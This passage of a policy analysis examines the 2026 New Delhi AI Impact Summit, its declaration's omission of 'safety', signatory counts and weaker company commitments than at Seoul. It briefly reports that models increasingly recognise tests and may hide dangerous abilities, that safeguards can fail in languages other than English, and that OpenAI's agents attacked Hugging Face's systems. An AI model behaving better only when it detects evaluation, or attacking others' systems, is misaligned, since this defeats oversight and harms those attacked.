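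The government network consists of public bodies that compare methods for testing advanced AI, and some can examine models before release. The Global South network consists mostly of independent organisations that study systems already in use, and it also lobbies for developing countries in international talks. The Indian government still has ties to it. Abhishek Singh, then head of the IndiaAI Mission, promised support, and Aneja said an Indian body would sit on the steering committee. The name is garbled in the transcript, but she may have meant the IndiaAI Safety Institute. Ravindran is on the scientific council.

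Thigo thought the network was "timely but also late". He pointed out that evaluators need access to the models, and that researchers in developing countries also lack computing power and experience in red-teaming. The network cannot solve the access problem alone. According to Digital Watch's summary, industry partners such as Microsoft committed to investing in infrastructure and sharing data. This would help, but it carries the same risk to independence as in the Trusted AI Commons. Several safety networks were starting at once, including in Africa and China, and Ravindran wanted them to divide up the work instead of competing.

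### The International AI Safety Report 2026

Although India is outside the government network, it has a formal part in the International AI Safety Report. The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, about two weeks before the summit. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and more than 100 experts contributed. A panel of nominees from about thirty countries and several international organisations advised on the content but did not control it. India's nominee was Ravindran, who chaired the working group and so knew the report well.

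The 2026 edition found that general-purpose AI had improved fastest in mathematics, coding and autonomous work, but still failed at some tasks that look simple. Leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. These findings describe the models of 2025, and later models are well beyond them. The report also found that AI use was spreading unevenly, with adoption probably below 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

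The International AI Safety Report 2026 sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. Several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Criminals and state-backed groups were using AI in cyberattacks. Safeguards had improved, but skilled attackers could still get round them, and the report recommended using several layers of protection together. It also found that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability might not show up in testing.

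At the launch of the Global South network, Singh acknowledged that the report identifies the risks of frontier models, but said that "just identifying the risk is not sufficient". He said countries also needed tools to find and address those risks, and his main example was the lack of benchmarks in India's 22 official languages. The Trusted AI Commons, a repository of tests, follows the same reasoning. Singh was right, but he did not address the report's finding about testing, which poses a problem for the Commons. If a model behaves better when it recognises an evaluation, a free and widely known benchmark will be less reliable than a private one because it is easier to recognise.

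### Local languages or frontier models?

The government argues that India should concentrate on local harms because it mostly uses AI that other countries build. In September 2026, amid international calls for a pause in AI development, ministry sources told reporters that India would not slow down, because it concentrates on applications and the worries are about frontier models (Rediff, *India Prioritises People-Centric AI Amidst Global Pause Calls*, 2026). On this view, an Indian team that spent its budget repeating British tests of AI models' biological weapons knowledge would add little, while nobody else is likely to test an AI health adviser in Odia or check a welfare system for caste bias.

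That is a good argument for where to start, but frontier models can also cause harm outside the countries that build them. NatStrat's *India's AI Gambit* argues that models able to help terrorists make chemical or biological weapons, or to undermine cybersecurity, threaten India's national security too. Shrivastava seems to agree at least partly. In October he cited Anthropic's restricted Mythos model and an attack by OpenAI's agents on the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, as reasons for proper regulation and guardrails.

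The two kinds of work also overlap. If a frontier model refuses to help with a cyberattack when asked in English but complies in Telugu, an evaluator who speaks Telugu can find that flaw in its safeguards with an ordinary account. University teams could do much of this work now, but they could not easily test a model before its release, or a version with the safeguards removed to show what the model can do. Developers are unlikely to give such versions to thirteen separate projects. They would want one trusted organisation with secure computers and staff who are allowed to handle dangerous information.

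So the distributed design is less of an obstacle than the critics suggest, but India still lacks a working hub. The British example suggests that a hub could get access without a new law, but would need permanent experts and companies willing to cooperate. India has bargaining power with AI companies, as NatStrat points out, because it supplies a large share of their customers, talent and data.

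## Whether New Delhi strengthened or weakened earlier safety commitments

At Bletchley Park, governments resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation on the risks of frontier AI and to extend it to more countries, partly through future "AI Safety Summits". Ninety countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, compared with twenty-eight at Bletchley, but the New Delhi text does not mention frontier AI.

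### The "Secure and Trusted AI" passage

The final text of the declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) covers the working group's subject in two short paragraphs headed "Secure and Trusted AI", although the group was called Safe and Trusted AI. The declaration does not contain the words "safe", "safety" or "risk", and it does not name any of the three earlier summits.

Security usually means protecting a system against attackers, who might steal a model or trick it into breaking its rules. Safety also covers harm that happens without an attacker, such as when an AI health adviser misreads a message about an emergency. The signatories also want AI to be "trustworthy and robust", which could cover such failures, but the passage does not obviously cover loss of control, one of the main worries at Bletchley. Singh and colleagues write that India broadened the earlier focus on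 safety to include security. That seems backwards, because the Bletchley signatories had already singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, while the new wording adds little and leaves out accidents.

One sentence from New Delhi closely resembles one from Bletchley. In 2023, governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks", and of actions to address them, was "especially urgent". In 2026, they noted that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important". The later sentence refers to "aspects" rather than "risks" and doesn't mention actions to address them. The drafters may not have had the Bletchley text in mind, but the comparison is still fair because twenty-six of the twenty-eight countries that endorsed that text also endorsed the later one.

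The signatories also recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest. The mention of policy frameworks leaves room for national laws. But the signatories do not give developers any special responsibility for safety, whereas governments at Bletchley had declared that developers of unusually powerful systems had "a particularly strong responsibility" for it.

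In the second paragraph, governments "recognize the development of" the Trusted AI Commons without promising to fund it, supply it with tools or use it. The same sentence covers "its voluntary guidance note", so the note has the same standing in the declaration as the Commons, although South Centre's list of outputs omits the note.

The declaration does not mention misinformation, surveillance or new pathogens, although an AFP report carried by Free Malaysia Today described it as cautious about such risks.

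### Counting the word "safety"

Singh and colleagues report a falling number of references to "AI safety", but their figures fit the words "safe" and "safety" better than the exact phrase. The table compares their count with the wording of the Bletchley text, the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the Prime Minister of Canada's copy of the Paris statement (2025), and the New Delhi Declaration.

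| Text | Singh and colleagues' count | "Safe" or "safety" | "AI safety" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 15 | 15 | 4 |
| Seoul Declaration | 14 | 12 | 7 |
| Paris statement | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| New Delhi Declaration | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Seoul figure reaches fourteen only if it includes the title and the word "safeguards". If only the exact phrase is counted, safety came up most often at Seoul, in a declaration little more than half as long as Bletchley's. Bletchley and Seoul both concentrated on safety and the drop came in Paris, so the texts do not show a steady decline.

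Some mentions also carry more weight than others. One of Bletchley's fifteen is in a resolution to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. Of the six in Paris, one is part of the Bletchley summit's name and two are in strings of adjectives. A government could use the word often without promising to test anything. The count also omits the Seoul ministers' statement, which had the most specific language about severe risks.

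Still, such a common adjective is unlikely to have gone from six uses to none by accident in a text about AI, especially when the responsible working group had it in its name. The Paris signatories had also commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. New Delhi's declaration has no such sentence, so the change goes beyond vocabulary.

### When the wording changed, and who wanted it

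Negotiators had settled the declaration's "Secure and Trusted AI" passage at least nine days before the leaders met, so they did not drop the word "safety" in last-minute bargaining at the summit. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that the Council's secretariat sent to national delegations on 10 February, contains the final passage word for word. The rest of the text also barely changed after that, apart from a few grammar corrections, though the list of endorsing countries still consisted of the placeholders A, B and C.

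The draft does not show who wanted the word "safety" left out. It is a revision, so comparing it with an earlier version might settle whether the word was ever in the text. Singh and colleagues write only that India did not push for the word, which is compatible with India preferring to omit it, another government objecting to it, or no government asking for it. In the Stimson Center's *Democratizing AI*, the transcript of an event before the summit, a speaker for the Indian hosts credited the earlier summits with groundwork on safety and said that India wanted to move "from commitments to outcomes". That helps explain the summit's emphasis, but neither the speaker's remarks nor the US government's dislike of the safety agenda is evidence of who edited the declaration.

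### The growing list of signatories

News reports give different totals because countries kept joining. *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that on 20 February India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected at least seventy signatories. The government then delayed publication by a day to collect more. On 21 February it announced 88 endorsements, which Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) breaks down into 86 countries and two international organisations. Three days later, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

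The final official list has 92 names, made up of 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Singh and colleagues' figure of 92 countries plus the two organisations counts the organisations twice. Colombia was probably the last to join, since it is missing from the list of 89 in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), and the countries IANS names account for the other additions.

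South Africa, Nigeria and Thailand endorsed the Paris statement but are not on the New Delhi list. Nigeria's absence is odd because it co-chaired the summit's working group on inclusion. China signed, although Perrigo describes it as "all but absent" from the summit, which fell in the week of Chinese New Year.

The United States and the United Kingdom, which had both refused to sign in Paris, signed this time. The American decision is the easier of the two to understand, because the declaration's outputs are voluntary and it creates no body with authority over anyone. That is compatible with the position of Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation and told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) similarly concludes that the US government may accept loose cooperation while opposing binding rules.

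The United States and India also signed a separate statement on AI that promised an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that India also joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains. Refusing to sign India's declaration in the same week would have been awkward for the United States, though no American official gave that as a reason for signing.

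Britain's signature is harder to explain, because the New Delhi text addresses neither of the British objections to the Paris statement. The text does not discuss global governance, and it mentions the security of AI systems but not national security. Britain had renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, so it may have been comfortable with the new vocabulary, but that alone hardly explains its decision to sign.

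### What companies promised in Seoul and in New Delhi

Companies made their own promises in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Vaishnaw announced on 19 February, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026). Thirteen companies signed. Telecom Live's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, and the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. Singh and colleagues add Amazon. The six American companies had already signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul.

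The companies made only two pledges. They will study how people use their systems and publish anonymised, aggregated findings to help governments understand the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. *The Big Picture*, an analysis by the consultancy The Asia Group, gives the next summit as the deadline. The companies will also strengthen their testing in underrepresented languages and cultural settings, including by developing datasets and benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *Global South at the heart of India AI plan* (2026).

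The table sets these pledges beside the Seoul text, as AGORA reproduces it.

| Subject | Seoul, 2024 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training | No counterpart |
| Thresholds | Define intolerable risk, with examples | No counterpart |
| Safeguards | Explain how they will keep risks below the thresholds | No counterpart |
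| Stopping | In the extreme, do not develop or deploy the model | No counterpart |
| Accountability | Assign roles, responsibilities and resources inside the company | No counterpart |
| Security | Protect unreleased models against theft and insiders | No counterpart |
| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming for severe threats | Testing across languages and cultures |
| Effects on society | Prioritise research on societal risks | Evidence on jobs, skills and productivity |
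| Publication | Safety frameworks by the Paris summit | Usage findings by the next summit |

Even security, the declaration's preferred word, has an entry only for Seoul. Perrigo points out that the New Delhi pledges did not overtly mention the earlier summits' work on risk. The pledges do not cancel that work, since Google or OpenAI can honour both sets of promises. But a summit deadline is one of the few things that put pressure on a company to keep a voluntary pledge, and New Delhi set a deadline for usage data without setting a new one for companies that had missed Seoul's deadline for publishing a safety framework.

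The language pledge could still improve safety. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) call it "a massive step forward", because many languages with millions of users appear in only one benchmark. They also warn that it could become a box-checking exercise. For example, a health benchmark translated from English may neglect the questions Indians have about tuberculosis, which is much more common in India than in most Western countries. They want people who know the language and the subject to help design the tests, independent researchers to run some of them, and companies to publish the results.

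The pledge seems to leave all of that to the companies, which can choose their own tools and methods, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*. A company could therefore measure how well its model summarises the news in Odia without checking whether the model's safeguards work in Odia. The joint tests by national institutes found somewhat weaker safeguards outside English, which suggests that checking safeguards matters more for safety than measuring summaries.

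The companies' pledges are separate from the declaration. Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* praises the declaration for emphasising usage data and multilingual models, but only the companies made promises about these. Governments that signed the declaration did not agree to check whether the companies keep their promises.

### The argument over dilution

Much of the criticism of New Delhi would apply equally to Bletchley and Seoul, because the texts from all three summits are non-binding. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, called the New Delhi declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises". According to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, Amnesty International called the summit "largely irrelevant and ineffective at advancing binding rights protections" and objected to mass surveillance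 in India.

Mark Brakel, director of policy at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, criticised the New Delhi summit specifically. He told Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever". He said none of this reached the official outcome, and the text of the declaration supports his claim.

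Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, was milder. He told AFP that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that having any at all mattered most. He wants governments to build on them until they have binding agreements. How realistic that is depends on whether voluntary promises tend to become stricter from one summit to the next. The companies' promises became less strict between Seoul and New Delhi.

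Kak also argued that if the United States refused the Paris statement but accepted this one, the industry must approve of the agenda. The breadth of support does suggest that signing required very little of governments. But the British case shows that a government's signature doesn't reliably indicate how strong a text is.

Singh and colleagues see the same breadth as an achievement. They stress that all the G7 countries, China and Russia endorsed one text, and they credit India's skill in balancing rival approaches. However, the United States and China had already signed together at Bletchley. Russia and more than sixty other countries have joined since then, many of them developing countries that use AI from abroad. Their membership would be valuable if a later summit took up testing or incident reporting, but for now it gives them little influence over developers. Anton Leicht, a visiting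 scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, told Perrigo that frontier systems come almost entirely from the United States, with "a little bit in China", so their developers don't need much of the world to weigh in. India may have some leverage through its customers and engineers, but a country like Fiji has hardly any.

Another defence is that New Delhi dealt with problems the earlier summits had neglected. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI auditing company Humane Intelligence, liked the summit's slogan, "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", because it made welfare a credible subject for an AI summit. The declaration does cover retraining for workers and AI's demand for energy, but it does not mention bias, privacy or human rights, all of which are in the Bletchley text. In the declaration, governments said less about both catastrophic risks and everyday harms than they had at Bletchley.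 The attention to everyday harms is in the working groups' products and the summit's panels.

The working group's tools are therefore a better defence of New Delhi's record on safety than the declaration is. The Trusted AI Commons is meant for ministries that want to test a product before buying it, and Bletchley and Seoul offered them very little. Brookings argues that safety persists as a practical problem of testing and standards. Its examples include the International AI Safety Report and an OECD scheme, of which a second version was in progress, through which companies report how they follow the G7's voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. Both projects began outside the New Delhi process, so they show that safety work continued but don't show that New Delhi strengthened it.

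The New Delhi Declaration weakened earlier commitments on frontier AI by not mentioning them. The summit did not repeal those commitments, and companies and governments can still keep them. But the commitments have no legal force, so they depend on someone asking about them, and the summits had been an obvious place to ask. The working group did offer help that importing countries had lacked.

### From New Delhi to Geneva

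Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. The United Nations has meanwhile started a parallel process. Its General Assembly confirmed forty members of an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and the first UN global dialogue on AI governance followed in July 2026. The signatories in Paris had supported both by name, but the New Delhi Declaration mentions neither. At the UN in July, India kept to the summit's theme of building capacity in developing countries.

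In the autumn, the Indian debate focused more on frontier models. Officials called for guardrails and promised a consultation paper, which was still overdue in early December. If India adopts rules for frontier models, it will go further at home than it asked other governments to go in February.

Singh and colleagues suggest that Switzerland work out what "secure" and "trustworthy" require in practice, so that others can check whether a company complies. They also suggest that it discuss a shared institution, modelled on the European physics laboratory CERN, to audit models for countries unable to do it themselves. Unlike a repository of tools, this institution could carry out audits itself, provided that developers gave it access to their models. But most leading developers are American, and the US delegation in New Delhi strongly opposed any mechanism for global governance.

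The thirteen companies' usage findings are a more modest test. They are due by the Geneva summit, and anyone will be able to see which companies have published them.
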